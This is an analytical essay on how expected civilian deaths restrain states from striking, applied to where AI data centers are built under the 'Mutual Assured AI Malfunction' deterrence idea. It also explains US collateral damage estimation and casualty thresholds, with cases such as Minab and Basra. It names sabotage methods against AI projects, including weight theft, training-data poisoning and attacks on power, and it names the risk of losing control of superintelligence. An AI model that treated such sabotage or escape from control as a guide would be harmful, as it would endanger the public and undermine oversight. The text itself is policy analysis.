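# Expected civilian casualties as a restraint on state use of force

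## Why expected civilian deaths might stop a strike, and why the siting of AI data centers matters

States sometimes cancel, delay or change an attack because they expect it to kill civilians. Military planners estimate the deaths beforehand, commanders and ministers limit how many they will accept, and voters, allies and courts may hold them to account afterwards. Scholars of war have long asked how strongly this restrains governments, and the question now applies to the very large data centers that companies are building to train and run artificial intelligence. Some strategists expect rival states to threaten these sites, and attackers have already hit data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine, as Hall (2026) reported in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*. If builders put such sites far from towns, an attack would kill fewer people but might also be easier to order.

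### Expected deaths, actual deaths and the attacker's own losses

Expected civilian deaths are the number of civilians an attacker predicts a strike will kill. The figure can be an average over very different outcomes. If planners think there is a one-in-ten chance that a strike will kill fifty civilians in a building, and that the building will otherwise be empty, the expected figure is five, even though the strike would kill either fifty or none.

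A strike may kill far more or fewer civilians than forecast. Queguiner, in an article on the precautions that the laws of war require, explains that the rules use flexible wording because mistakes and misjudgements are inevitable. A commander who expects two deaths is not restrained by the forty he goes on to cause, and a mistaken forecast of forty can stop a strike that would have killed nobody. Evidence about restraint therefore has to come from what decision-makers believed at the time, which is harder to establish than a death toll.

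Losses among the attacker's own troops are a separate concern from civilian deaths, and reducing one sometimes increases the other. A pilot who stays high, for example, is safer from ground fire but may be less able to see who is below. Missiles and drones put few of the attacker's people at risk, so civilians can make up most or all of the deaths that planners foresee.

An estimate of civilian deaths also depends on which civilians the attacker counts. Staff at a commercial site are usually civilians. The attacker may or may not include knock-on deaths, which come later from the loss of services such as power, hospital systems or emergency calls. These deaths matter most at a dual-use facility, which serves both military and civilian purposes, such as a data center that holds an air force's files and a hospital's records.

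Restraint here means the extent to which expected civilian deaths make a state less likely to strike, or lead it to choose a different time, weapon or target.

### How an expected death becomes a cost

Expected civilian deaths can stop a strike only if someone with power over it cares about them, or fears someone who does. Most directly, a leader or officer may not want to kill innocent people. This kind of conscience can stop a secret strike as well as a public one, but it is hard to observe because leaders have good reason to claim it even when they do not feel it.

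Military rules and law also constrain attackers before a strike. A planner whose estimate of civilian deaths passes a set limit must ask a superior for permission, and a legal adviser may object. Even a commander who does not care about civilians may therefore hold back because someone else in the chain of command will not approve the strike. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, explains that attackers must take account of incidental harm to civilians even when the target is lawful. The central rule, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Like the definition above, this rule is based on expected harm.

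Voters react to deaths they hear about and blame on their government, so a leader has to guess whether the deaths will come out, whether people will believe the reports, and whether anyone will care by the next election. Allies make a similar judgement and can act on it by withholding bases, airspace or intelligence. In the country attacked, anger over the deaths can bring in recruits, stiffen resistance and push the government to retaliate when it might otherwise have settled.

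The same ten expected deaths can therefore have serious consequences for one leader and almost none for another. Sabotage is easier to deny than a missile salvo. If nobody can establish who sabotaged a site, voters and allies have no one to punish, and conscience and internal rules are the only restraints left.

### A rule for the decision

A simple inequality sets this cost beside the others. Suppose a state strikes when

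G > M + R + C

where G is the gain it expects, M is the military cost (munitions, aircraft, its own casualties), R is the retaliation it expects, weighted by its likelihood, and C is the cost it attaches to civilian deaths. C is the number of expected deaths multiplied by whatever cost the government puts on each. Real governments do not add up units like this, but the rule helps to show when civilian deaths can decide the matter.

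The numbers here are invented. Destroying a data center beside a town is worth 100 units to the attacker, and the operation costs 10. Planners expect 40 civilian deaths and the government puts half a unit on each, so C is 20. The decision then depends on retaliation:

| Expected retaliation (R) | Total cost, counting civilian deaths | Decision | Total cost, ignoring them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
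| 40 | 70 | Strike | 50 | Strike |
| 80 | 110 | Hold back | 90 | Strike |
| 200 | 230 | Hold back | 210 | Hold back |

Removing civilian deaths from the sum changes the decision only when R is 80. At 40 the state attacks anyway, and at 200 the fear of retaliation is enough to stop it. In general, C decides the matter only when the gain exceeds the military cost and retaliation together, but by no more than C:

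0 < G − M − R ≤ C

With these figures, R has to be at least 70 and below 90. If a government counted each death as two units, C would be 80 and the range would widen to between 10 and 90. There would be no such range if the government gave the deaths no weight.

Moving a data center rarely brings expected deaths to zero, because people work there. Suppose moving it from beside a town to a remote site cuts expected deaths from 40 to 4. C then drops from 20 to 2, and the state strikes whenever R is below 88, rather than below 70. An outside observer will not know R. If the observer assumes that every value between 0 and 200 is equally likely, the chance of a strike is 35 percent beside the town and 44 percent at the remote site. With no expected civilian deaths, it would be 45 percent. Expected deaths therefore reduce the chance of a strike by ten percentage points beside the town and by one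 point at the remote site.

But governments usually have more choices than striking or not striking. If R is 80, the attacker could wait for night, when planners expect 10 deaths and C is only 5. Even if darkness cut the gain from 100 to 97, the total cost would be 95 and the strike would go ahead. Restraint would have delayed the strike and led to thirty fewer expected deaths, but it would not have prevented the attack on the data center.

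R may also rise with the death toll, because a government whose citizens have just died is under more pressure to retaliate. An analyst should count that pressure only once, under R or C, but moving the site away from people reduces it either way. Remote siting could therefore weaken the restraint on an attacker by more than the example suggests.

Formal work on nuclear war contains a threshold of the same kind. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state weighing a nuclear first strike compares a prize V, which it wins with probability π, against the destruction W of a nuclear war if the strike fails (the paper's own symbol is D) and a cost I that it pays either way. The strike becomes worthwhile when V exceeds

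V* = (I + (1 − π)W) / π

If π, the chance of disarming the enemy, is 0.8, I is 10 and W is 100, the prize has to exceed 37.5. If W rises to 1,000, this threshold rises to 262.5, and if π then falls to 0.1, it rises to 9,100. The formula has no separate term for civilians in the country attacked. Between nuclear powers, fear of retaliation may deter a strike before anyone considers how many people live near the target.

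### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the advice on siting

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) first proposed moving data centers away from people as part of a system of deterrence. The paper addresses the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone possessed it might dominate every rival and even escape nuclear deterrence. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Rivals who expected either outcome would threaten to sabotage the project, and that threat would discourage states from racing ahead.

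The three authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence arrangement in which states threaten to disable any rival's bid for dominance through AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, which deters attacks by threatening retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM instead relies on preemption, with states acting before a rival's project succeeds, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear program.

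Most of the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind would not involve explosives. States could steal a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), corrupt its training data, make chips fail more often, or interfere with cooling and power. Physical attacks on data centers or their power plants come late in the escalation they describe, and they think such attacks are likely unnecessary. They want states to improve their cyberattacks partly to avoid physical ones. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ranks the steps China might take against American AI by severity, from cyberattacks through missile strikes to nuclear detonations, and judges them far less likely as the severity grows. Deaths from blast and fire therefore matter only for the less likely steps.

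Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise building data centers in remote locations so that cities would stay out of the crossfire if an attack came. They cite the Cold War, when the superpowers deliberately placed missile silos and command facilities far from major population centers. The Intercept (2026) makes the same comparison less enthusiastically, noting that the silo fields of the Upper Midwest formed a "nuclear sponge" meant to draw Soviet warheads towards farmland.

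The comparison is imperfect. Thick concrete protects a missile silo, and the missile inside can be used to retaliate. A data center has no such weapon, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily. Any retaliation would have to come from the owner's government, using other forces. Because the site itself has much less protection, the people living around it could be a larger share of what deters an attacker.

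Remote siting means placing AI campuses far from towns and cities so that an attack on them would kill few civilians. An AI campus is a large site of data centers, often with its own power supply, built to train or run AI models. One proposed campus in rural Utah would cover forty thousand acres and have its own gas pipeline and nine-gigawatt power station, according to Vogt and Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute. They also report that developers plan to build 67 percent of new American data centers in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Many sites will therefore be in the countryside regardless of deterrence. Cloud services are harder to move to remote areas, because customers usually choose a nearby region to keep delays short.

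The advice also fits an older legal duty under Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to avoid, as far as feasible, locating military objectives in or near densely populated areas. McKenzie and Massingham see nothing in the wording that would exclude computer networks, although its drafters were thinking of tanks and soldiers. In *Data Centers at War*, Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) apply the concern directly to data centers, arguing that where states allow them in peacetime may determine the risks civilians face in war.

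### Sparing civilians, or making the strike easier

Building AI data centers far from populated areas spares civilians if a strike comes, but it may also make a strike more likely, because it removes one of the attacker's reasons for holding back.

Delaney recommends remote sites so that rivals can sabotage them "with less loss of life and lower escalation risk", but only for readers who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. He advises readers who prefer the race to harden data centers and spread training across many places instead. Making a site less risky to attack would suit a supporter of MAIM, because it makes the threat of sabotage more believable, but it would not suit a government that just wants its data centers left alone.

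The invented example strongly supports the protective reading if only deaths at the site are counted. A data center beside the town has a 35 percent chance of being hit by a strike that would kill 40 people, which gives 14 expected deaths. The chance rises to 44 percent at the remote site, but a strike there would kill only 4, so expected deaths fall below 2. Moving the data center would increase expected deaths only if it made a strike more than ten times as likely, which is impossible when the chance starts at 35 percent.

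Remote siting can lead to more expected deaths if a strike might start a wider war. Suppose each strike carries a one percent chance of a war that kills 100,000 people, which adds 1,000 expected deaths per strike. Total expected deaths are then 364 beside the town and about 442 at the remote site. The two totals are equal when the risk of war adds about 136 deaths per strike. But Delaney's point about escalation suggests that a strike that kills few people may also be less likely to start a war. If that reduces the added deaths per strike at the remote site to below about 823, remote siting saves lives overall again.

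Even when no civilians are near the target, concerns about legality, escalation or the credibility of the threat can each stop a strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that firing missiles at a rival's data center risks nuclear escalation, and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that a system of mutual sabotage would work at all.

The stakes in MAIM also make it hard to say how much civilian deaths would count. A government that believes a rival is about to gain total power over it will put an enormous value on stopping the project, but if the rival has nuclear weapons, the expected retaliation is enormous too. Compared with these stakes, a few dozen deaths might hardly matter, or they could tip a decision on which the cabinet was evenly split. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that, once officials grasp the danger, states will have little difficulty justifying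 sabotage at home and abroad, but they make no separate estimate for attacks that kill civilians. If states could justify those attacks just as easily, the prospect of objections from voters and allies would do little to protect a data center even in the middle of a city, and moving it out would remove little restraint.

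## How armed forces estimate civilian deaths before a strike, and how wrong the estimates are

Before a government can weigh civilian deaths against the value of a target, it has to estimate how many there will be. Militaries predict harm to civilians and civilian buildings near a target through a procedure called collateral damage estimation (CDE). In the United States, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, sets the method. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) combined an older estimation manual with the policy on sites that US forces must not attack. A revised edition (2015) drew on experience from Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and the campaign against the Islamic State.

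A 2021 edition has since replaced both, so some of the rules in the 2015 text may be out of date. The new edition remains classified, according to Defense Daily. The European Union has its own guidance on limiting collateral damage in operations it leads, and the French armed forces have a national version of the estimation method.

### The no-strike list

US planners start from a list of places they may not attack. Each regional command keeps a no-strike list for the countries in its area and records each site's location, outline and function in a shared intelligence database. A site's function determines whether it belongs on the list. Category I, the more sensitive group, includes hospitals, schools, religious and cultural sites, embassies, aid organizations, refugee camps, prisons, dams, and plants that could release toxic chemicals. Category II includes homes, markets, stadiums, food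 stores, and utilities and services such as power stations, banks and police stations. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides, also put buildings of unknown function in category II, but the 2015 tables have no such entry.

Data centers are in neither category, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow commands to add computer networks and information storage sites when they support a protected function such as a hospital or water control.

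A site such as a school can lose its protection if fighters store weapons in it, and a commander may then approve an attack. The regional command normally has to take the site off the no-strike list and record its military use first, although forces can skip this step if the target is fleeting or they are under fire from it. The rules for each operation determine whether forces may attack a dual-use facility, but planners must always count the civilians inside as possible casualties.

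Mistakes in the database carry over into the estimate. Commands are supposed to use images less than 90 days old, or less than 180 days old if intelligence shows no sign of change. But under a footnote in the 2015 edition, this limit does not require anyone to update the database. An analyst could therefore use a recent image of a building but rely on an old record of what people used it for.

### The five questions

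Under the 2015 instruction, planners must answer five questions before engaging any target:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings, human shields, or toxic or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
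5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

The Joint Staff defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the object is a legitimate military target. In 2009 the first question for the analyst estimating the damage was whether they could identify the target. The 2015 edition changed the question because identification is mainly other people's job, and the analyst now only confirms that those people have done it.

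Casualties include the injured as well as the dead. The question in the 2009 slides is how many civilians an attack will injure or kill, and the later calculation has no separate figure for each. Some of the people in an official estimate would therefore survive, and a commander who treats the whole number as deaths will overstate the expected death toll.

The third question covers much of the restraint that changes a strike without canceling it. A delayed fuze lets a bomb bury itself before exploding, so the ground absorbs most of the fragments. A fuze that sets the bomb off in the air reduces blast damage to buildings but exposes people outdoors to more fragments. Most fragments fly forward, so aircraft can approach on a heading that sends the fragments away from homes. Planners can also move the aimpoint or use walls and other buildings as shielding.

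### The collateral effects radius

Analysts use the collateral effects radius to draw a boundary around the target. This radius is the distance from the point of impact within which they judge that a given weapon endangers people or buildings other than the target. They measure it from the aimpoint or from the edge of the target, then check for civilian sites inside the boundary.

The radius combines the reach of the weapon's effects with an allowance for error. Analysts calculate the total error as

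TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

CE90 is the radius of a circle around the aimpoint in which 90 percent of munitions should land. TLE90 is the distance from the target's estimated coordinates within which its true position should lie 90 percent of the time. If CE90 is 6 meters and TLE90 is 8 meters, the total error is 10 meters, the square root of 6² + 8².

The Joint Chiefs of Staff build some caution into the tables by rounding the values up and by assuming that each precision-guided weapon uses the least accurate guidance system available for its warhead.

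People outside the radius can still be seriously wounded. For most of the procedure, the radius marks the distance at which a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground has less than a ten percent chance of a serious wound. If fifty people stood just beyond it, each with a risk close to ten percent, planners could expect almost five serious wounds but would still rate the target as low risk. The tables probably overstate the risk, so the real figure would be smaller, though not zero.

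The tables can also underestimate how far a weapon's effects reach, because they assume soft soil and rolling ground. The Joint Chiefs warn that the effects may reach much farther across flat, open land.

### From the first check to a casualty estimate

Analysts work through up to five levels. At each one they rate the risk of collateral damage as low or high. If it is low, forces may attack under the conditions for that level; otherwise, the analysis continues.

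| Level | What analysts consider | What lets a target pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target's identity, legal status and civilian uses; toxic and environmental hazards; civilian sites within the largest radius of any conventional weapon | A purely military target with no such hazards, and no civilian sites or protected human shields within the radius |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons as a group | No civilian site within the radius for that group |
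| 3 | A particular warhead, fuze and delivery system, including unguided bombs and artillery | The nearest civilian site is at or beyond the radius for that combination |
| 4 | The construction of nearby buildings and how well they resist blast | Every building is at or beyond the blast radius, and no outdoor civilian site is inside the level 3 radius |
| 5 | Civilian casualties by day, by night and during special events | The estimate is at or below the casualty threshold for at least one of those times |

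The restrictions on the attacker tighten at higher levels. If a target passes at level 1, forces can use almost any conventional weapon, because even the largest radius contains no civilian site. To pass at level 4, they may need one specific warhead that explodes underground or inside the target. These restrictions reduce the risk to civilians but can make the mission more likely to fail or expose aircrews to more danger.

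Level 4 also depends on the assumption that most civilians nearby are indoors, where analysts treat collapsing walls and flying debris as the main danger. The Level 4 radius is the distance beyond which blast should cause less than one percent structural damage to a building. But the Joint Chiefs acknowledge that no one has characterized the effects of debris thrown by the blast, even though troops have seen it become a significant hazard.

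Only level 5 produces a casualty estimate. When a target passes at an earlier level, the commander receives none, which in practice amounts to a forecast of zero. Some targets must go to level 5 however far they are from other buildings. These include dual-use facilities, targets with protected human shields, and sites where planners cannot prevent a toxic or environmental hazard.

### The level 5 calculation

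For each affected building, the Joint Chiefs of Staff give this formula:

Casualty estimate = (affected area ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

Analysts calculate the affected area in square feet by multiplying a building's length, width and number of floors by the fraction of the building that the weapon would affect, which they estimate in steps of five percent. They take population density, in people per thousand square feet, from tables for each region that give separate figures for day, night and special events. Oak Ridge National Laboratory produces the underlying data. The tables distinguish schools, hospitals, restaurants, warehouses, foundries and many other kinds of building, but they have no entry for data centers.

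The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. Analysts use 1 for people outdoors and for any building that lies at least partly in the inner half of the radius. They use 0.25 for a building if only the outer half reaches it. For a dual-use target the factor is always 1. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs added a method for counting only part of a large dual-use facility. Analysts count the part within the level 3 radius for a weapon exploding in the open, because they do not assume the walls protect the people inside from fragments.

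The densities are meant to be on the high side, since the tables use standard maximum figures for each activity. Commanders can replace these figures with better information, such as a week of observation showing that an office empties at six.

In this invented example, the target is a telephone exchange used by both the army and the public, with an apartment block next door. The bomb would explode inside the exchange, and only the outer half of its blast radius would reach the apartments.

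| | Telephone exchange | Apartment block |
|---|---|---|
| Length × width × floors | 100 × 50 × 2 = 10,000 sq ft | 80 × 50 × 4 = 16,000 sq ft |
| Fraction affected | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Affected area | 6,000 sq ft | 4,000 sq ft |
| People per 1,000 sq ft by day | 3 | 2 |
| People per 1,000 sq ft by night | 0.4 | 6 |
| Casualty factor | 1 | 0.25 |
| Casualties by day | 18 | 2 |
| Casualties by night | 2.4 | 6 |

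Analysts add up the estimates for the buildings and round up, which gives 20 casualties by day and 9 by night. If the casualty threshold, above which a strike needs higher approval, is 10, forces can attack at night without that approval. Counting the whole exchange instead of 60 percent of it would raise the daytime total to 32.

Small changes in the inputs can alter the decision. If the corner of the apartment block lay just inside the inner half of the radius, its casualty factor would rise to 1 even if the affected fraction stayed the same. The total would then be 26 by day and 27 by night, so the strike would need higher approval at any hour. A mistake of a few feet would have tripled the nighttime estimate from 9 to 27. Doubling the number of residents at home would also push the nighttime total over the threshold, from 9 to 15.

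### Human shields, toxic plumes and what the method leaves out

Human shields are civilians whom fighters place around a target, or who place themselves there, to hinder an attack. US policy treats volunteers as participants in the fighting, and planners leave them out of the estimate. Planners count people whom the enemy has forced or tricked into being there, and anyone whose status is unknown, but since 2015 they have been able to leave out those whom a different weapon or method would protect. They add the remaining people directly to the total, without applying a density or casualty factor.

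Toxic releases need separate modeling because a plume from a refinery, fertilizer plant or nuclear power station can spread far beyond the blast. If the target could produce a plume, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency estimates the casualties and planners add them to the total. If the danger comes from a neighboring plant, planners add those casualties only when they cannot find a way to keep the weapon's effects away from it. Otherwise they warn the commander but leave these casualties out of the total, even though a stray bomb could still hit the plant. Other agencies estimate the harm from flooding and from contaminated air, water or soil.

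The method leaves out several causes of civilian deaths. Planners assume that weapons work as designed, so the estimate does not allow for a failed guidance system. It includes passing cars and pedestrians only if their presence is predictable with reasonable certainty, and it excludes secondary explosions, such as a fuel tank or an ammunition store blowing up after the strike. The method is not required for tank cannons or for most guns and rockets that aircraft fire directly at a target. When time is short, an aircrew or an observer on the ground can make a quicker field estimate, which the Joint Chiefs describe as a degraded version of the full process.

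The method doesn't cover nuclear weapons or cyberattacks either. In 2015 the US military had no joint procedure for estimating the collateral effects of a cyberattack, and the Joint Chiefs told commands to develop their own around the same five questions. They noted that physical distance may matter less in a network than the number of links to the next system. Military and civilian users often share networks, so damage can spread from one to the other. Most of the sabotage imagined under MAIM would be by cyberattack, and planners could do little to estimate whom it might harm with a formula made for buildings and blast.

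A high estimate, even a careful one, can move the decision to someone more senior, but it does not by itself prohibit the strike. The instruction lists the mission, the risk to friendly forces and wider strategy among the considerations that may outweigh the estimate. Planners may not use the method as the sole justification for delaying an attack on a lawful target, and the method does not limit the right of self-defense.

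### How the estimates compare with what happens

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders not to treat the estimates as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". The Pentagon describes its process as rigorous and says it regularly updates the method using analyses of weapons and strikes. But according to Defense Daily, it sees no need for statistics on how well its estimation software performs in operations. Without such statistics, it is hard to tell whether strikes forecast to cause five casualties usually cause two, five or fifteen.

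More accurate estimates could help attackers as well as civilians. Defense Daily quotes an argument that correcting overestimates would give US forces more freedom of action, while correcting underestimates would remedy the opposite error. An accurate method would therefore not always produce more restraint, since some strikes now seem unacceptable only because planners have overestimated the harm to civilians.

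Results from completed strikes also give a skewed picture of how accurate estimates are, because estimates can be right on average but well short for the strikes that go ahead. If 100 proposed strikes would each kill 10 civilians, and planners estimate 5 deaths for half of them and 15 for the rest, the estimates are right on average. But if commanders approve only strikes with estimates of 10 or below, they will carry out the 50 with low estimates, expecting 250 deaths and causing 500. The other 50 would also have stayed within the limit, but nobody will find that out because they never took place.

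The most useful evidence concerns the kind of mistake planners make. In a radius error, planners misjudge how far the weapon's effects reach. They know an apartment block is there, but wrongly think it is outside the danger area or that only a few of its residents are at risk. In an occupancy or identity error, they do not know who is in the building or have mistaken it for something else. More accurate bombs and better blast models can reduce radius errors, but they do not protect a family whose house analysts have mistaken for a command post, and a more accurate bomb is more likely to hit that house.

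The military's experience suggests that the second problem is larger. In a footnote to the 2015 instruction, which is mostly about distances, fuzes and floor areas, the Joint Chiefs report that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. They give no figures, and these incidents may not account for most of the deaths. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military, also found that misidentification was a leading cause.

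For a 2017 *New York Times Magazine* investigation, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited airstrike sites in northern Iraq and interviewed survivors and witnesses. They also found that the US-led coalition had killed civilians far more often than it acknowledged. Some victims had lived close to a real Islamic State target, but in many other cases the journalists found signs of poor or outdated intelligence.

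Their work is a better test of the coalition's casualty counts than of its forecasts, because they compared what they found with the deaths the coalition later admitted. But missed deaths also affect forecasts, because a military that updates its estimation method from its own strike records can't correct for deaths it never learned about. In a 2022 assessment required by Congress, the RAND Corporation, a research organization, identified weaknesses in how US forces look for and investigate civilian harm.

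### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, Iran. A video still in Hindustan Times' *Investigation* (2026) appears to show a US Tomahawk cruise missile landing near the school, according to experts who spoke to Reuters. A United Nations fact-finding mission later concluded that the missile was aimed at the school and that at least 156 people died, most of them children, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The World Socialist Web Site's *UN report finds "reasonable grounds" for US war crimes in missile strike* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

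If US forces aimed at the school and hit it, the collateral effects radius does not explain the deaths, because the children were inside the target. Explaining them requires knowing what the people who chose the aimpoint believed the building was.

One explanation is that they were relying on old information. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior US commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, but the account is consistent with the weakness in the procedure. A school belongs in category I of the no-strike list. If the database wrongly lists it as a military building with no civilian use, analysts will not treat it as protected or dual-use and will count no civilians inside. If nothing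 else civilian lies within the radius, the target could pass at level 1, the level for strikes with the lowest risk of collateral damage.

Alternatively, someone in the chain of command may have known about the school, or strongly suspected it, and let the strike proceed. In that case the estimate would not be the main failure, because the attack went ahead despite the information. The Pentagon's inquiry might show which explanation is right. It had reportedly ended by June, but the Pentagon had released no findings, according to Iran Herald's *Critics fear U.S. may bury the truth of Minab* (2026), which put the death toll at around 170. An Associated Press investigation also left many questions open, and Pentagon silence and Iranian propaganda both hampered independent inquiry, according to Skai.gr's *Κρίση στη Μέση Ανατολή* (2026).

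The UN mission investigated a second US strike, in Lamerd, where a missile scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and nearby homes and 22 people died, according to YAC News. The spread of fragments mattered in that strike, so an error in the radius is a more plausible part of the explanation there than in Minab.

### Deaths that are missing from the estimate

Concern for civilians cannot stop a strike if nobody expects it to kill any. In the rule G > M + R + C, with C at half a unit per expected death, a forecast of 156 deaths would have added 78 units to the cost of attacking the school. A forecast of zero would have added nothing, even if the government had valued each life a hundred times more highly. Public opinion, law and conscience can make leaders care more about the deaths they foresee, but that makes no difference when the forecast is zero.

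Leaders can partly make up for this by counting the chance that a target has been misidentified. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a supposed barracks is now a school, where a strike would kill 150 people, that chance adds 15 expected deaths. The level 5 formula has no term for this. Analysts either establish that the target is military or stop the process, and once they have established it, the estimate leaves out any remaining doubt. Some rules do favour caution. Planners must treat human shields of unknown status as protected, and must assume that a school or clinic on a military base still serves civilians unless someone confirms otherwise. But these rules help only when planners know that the people, school or clinic are there.

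Even when planners identify everything correctly, their estimate can omit deaths caused by the loss of services after a strike. The worksheet has lines for people in and around the buildings, human shields, and toxic releases, floods and contamination, but none for these deaths. A commander may still consider them when judging whether the harm would be excessive. But if the official estimate for a dual-use facility is four casualties, and another thirty people would die over the following week because its services had stopped, the commander will compare only the four with the threshold.

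## Limits on expected deaths, and who may approve more

A casualty threshold determines who may approve a strike. The commander running the operation can order an attack if expected civilian casualties do not exceed the threshold. In the US system that Defense Daily describes, a request above the threshold could go to the head of the air operations center, the regional commander, the defense secretary or even the president.

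The threshold does not prohibit any strike. If it is 10, a strike with an estimate of 40 can still go ahead with the right person's approval. A low estimate does not make a strike lawful either, because the legal rule against excessive harm contains no number. Eight expected deaths might be excessive if the target is a single sentry. The threshold also applies to each strike separately, so a commander could order a hundred strikes with estimates of 10, expecting 1,000 casualties, without seeking higher approval.

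A limit on expected civilian deaths can still restrain an attacker when a senior official has the power to approve more. The official may refuse, and even one who always agrees takes time to reach and becomes responsible for the result. A planner who expects a strike to kill 12 civilians may prefer to reduce the estimate to 9 by choosing a smaller bomb rather than seek approval.

### How the US military came to use a number

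Before 2001, US commanders mostly relied on their own judgement of what harm was proportionate. On October 7, 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, the crew of an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, who headed the Predator operations cell, told Defense Daily that a general wanted to fire but a military lawyer from Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, stopped him. The lawyer objected that nobody could prove the four people around Omar were not civilians. Omar drove away and the crew lost him.

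Several months later Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. According to Gersten, a general who knew that the limit was six could then fire at a target with four people around it, and the lawyers would have to stand down. Gersten dislikes the practice because he thinks no number can allow for the confusion of combat. His account is only one officer's recollection, but it suggests that the US military adopted thresholds partly to make strikes easier to approve.

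The limit also depended on the target. Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander.

### Iraq in 2003

Human Rights Watch reported that during the invasion of Iraq, any strike estimated to cause more than 30 civilian casualties needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Common Dreams' *How many civilian deaths are acceptable* (2009) quotes a question to the Pentagon in which Senator John Kerry put the figure at 50. British records from the war support the figure of 30.

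Rumsfeld seems to have approved every strike request he received. The World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan source drawing on a US general's briefing, reported that he received more than 50 and authorized them all. In a question to the Pentagon, Kerry cited a *New York Times* report that Rumsfeld had approved more than 50 strikes, but Kerry did not mention whether Rumsfeld had refused any. The Pentagon's answer is classified.

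Rumsfeld may have approved every strike because he would have approved anything, or because commanders had already dropped or redesigned the strikes they thought he would reject. It is impossible to tell how much the threshold restrained them without a record of the strikes that planners abandoned at 35 expected deaths or changed to bring the estimate down to 29.

Rumsfeld reviewed about fifty of the more than 20,000 strikes that coalition aircraft carried out during the three-week invasion, or about one in 400. Iraq Body Count, a group that compiles reported deaths, found that US-led forces killed 6,882 civilians between March 20 and April 30, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. Even if each of the fifty strikes had caused 50 casualties, the total would be only 2,500, including the injured. Most of the deaths therefore probably came from ground fighting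 and from strikes that didn't need Rumsfeld's approval.

The inquiry also traced one request for approval. On April 4, 2003, British planners assessed an attack on houses in Basra where they expected to find Ali Hassan al-Majid, the Iraqi general known as Chemical Ali. They estimated 39 civilian casualties by day and 51 by night, without counting anyone inside the target houses. Because both figures were above 30, the request went to the senior British commander for the war and then to Geoff Hoon, the British defence secretary. The commander advised that the harm would not be excessive if the attack got al-Majid, and Hoon agreed the same day.

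Al-Majid reportedly left before the attack could begin. While waiting for him to return, the British commander also asked Central Command, which agreed on condition that the aircraft carry only 500-pound bombs rather than a mix of 500- and 1,000-pound ones. Early the next morning US forces dropped seven bombs. Four hit the target and exploded, one hit it but did not explode, and two missed.

British forces believed al-Majid had escaped. One neighbour said the attack had killed ten members of his family, four of them children, and another reported the deaths of seven more children. Officials later concluded that the first neighbour's claim was true and suspected that the two stray bombs had hit his house. Senior review had reduced the size of the bombs but had not stopped the strike on a residential street, even though estimated civilian deaths were well over the threshold.

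### The Islamic State campaign and the end of the number

US forces used a much lower threshold against the Islamic State from 2014. It was zero for most targets, so officers had to request approval for any strike expected to cause a civilian casualty. Accounts differ on when this changed. Defense Daily dates the loosening to the end of 2016, but Common Dreams (2016) cites a *USA Today* report that the campaign's commander, Sean MacFarland, had been able to approve strikes expected to kill up to 10 civilians without asking Central Command since fall 2015. Both accounts could be right if officers below MacFarland kept the stricter limit for longer.

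Requests above the limit again met little resistance. Gersten, by then a deputy commander of the campaign, described waking General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilian deaths. He said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". Gersten may not have meant the figure literally, but he was describing a senior officer who left the judgement to the people running the strike. He added that discussions about a target could take hours when there was time for them. An attacker might therefore lose a fleeting target while seeking approval, even if approval was certain.

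David Deptula, a retired air force general, told Defense Daily that a limit of zero expected civilian deaths went far beyond what the law requires and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less civilian harm. Both claims could be true, since a strict limit could save people near the targets while prolonging the danger to people under the group's rule. Neither man gave figures for comparing the two effects.

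Any limit on expected deaths also depends on the accuracy of the estimate. In March 2017 a US bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known, so concern for that many civilians probably would have stopped the attack.

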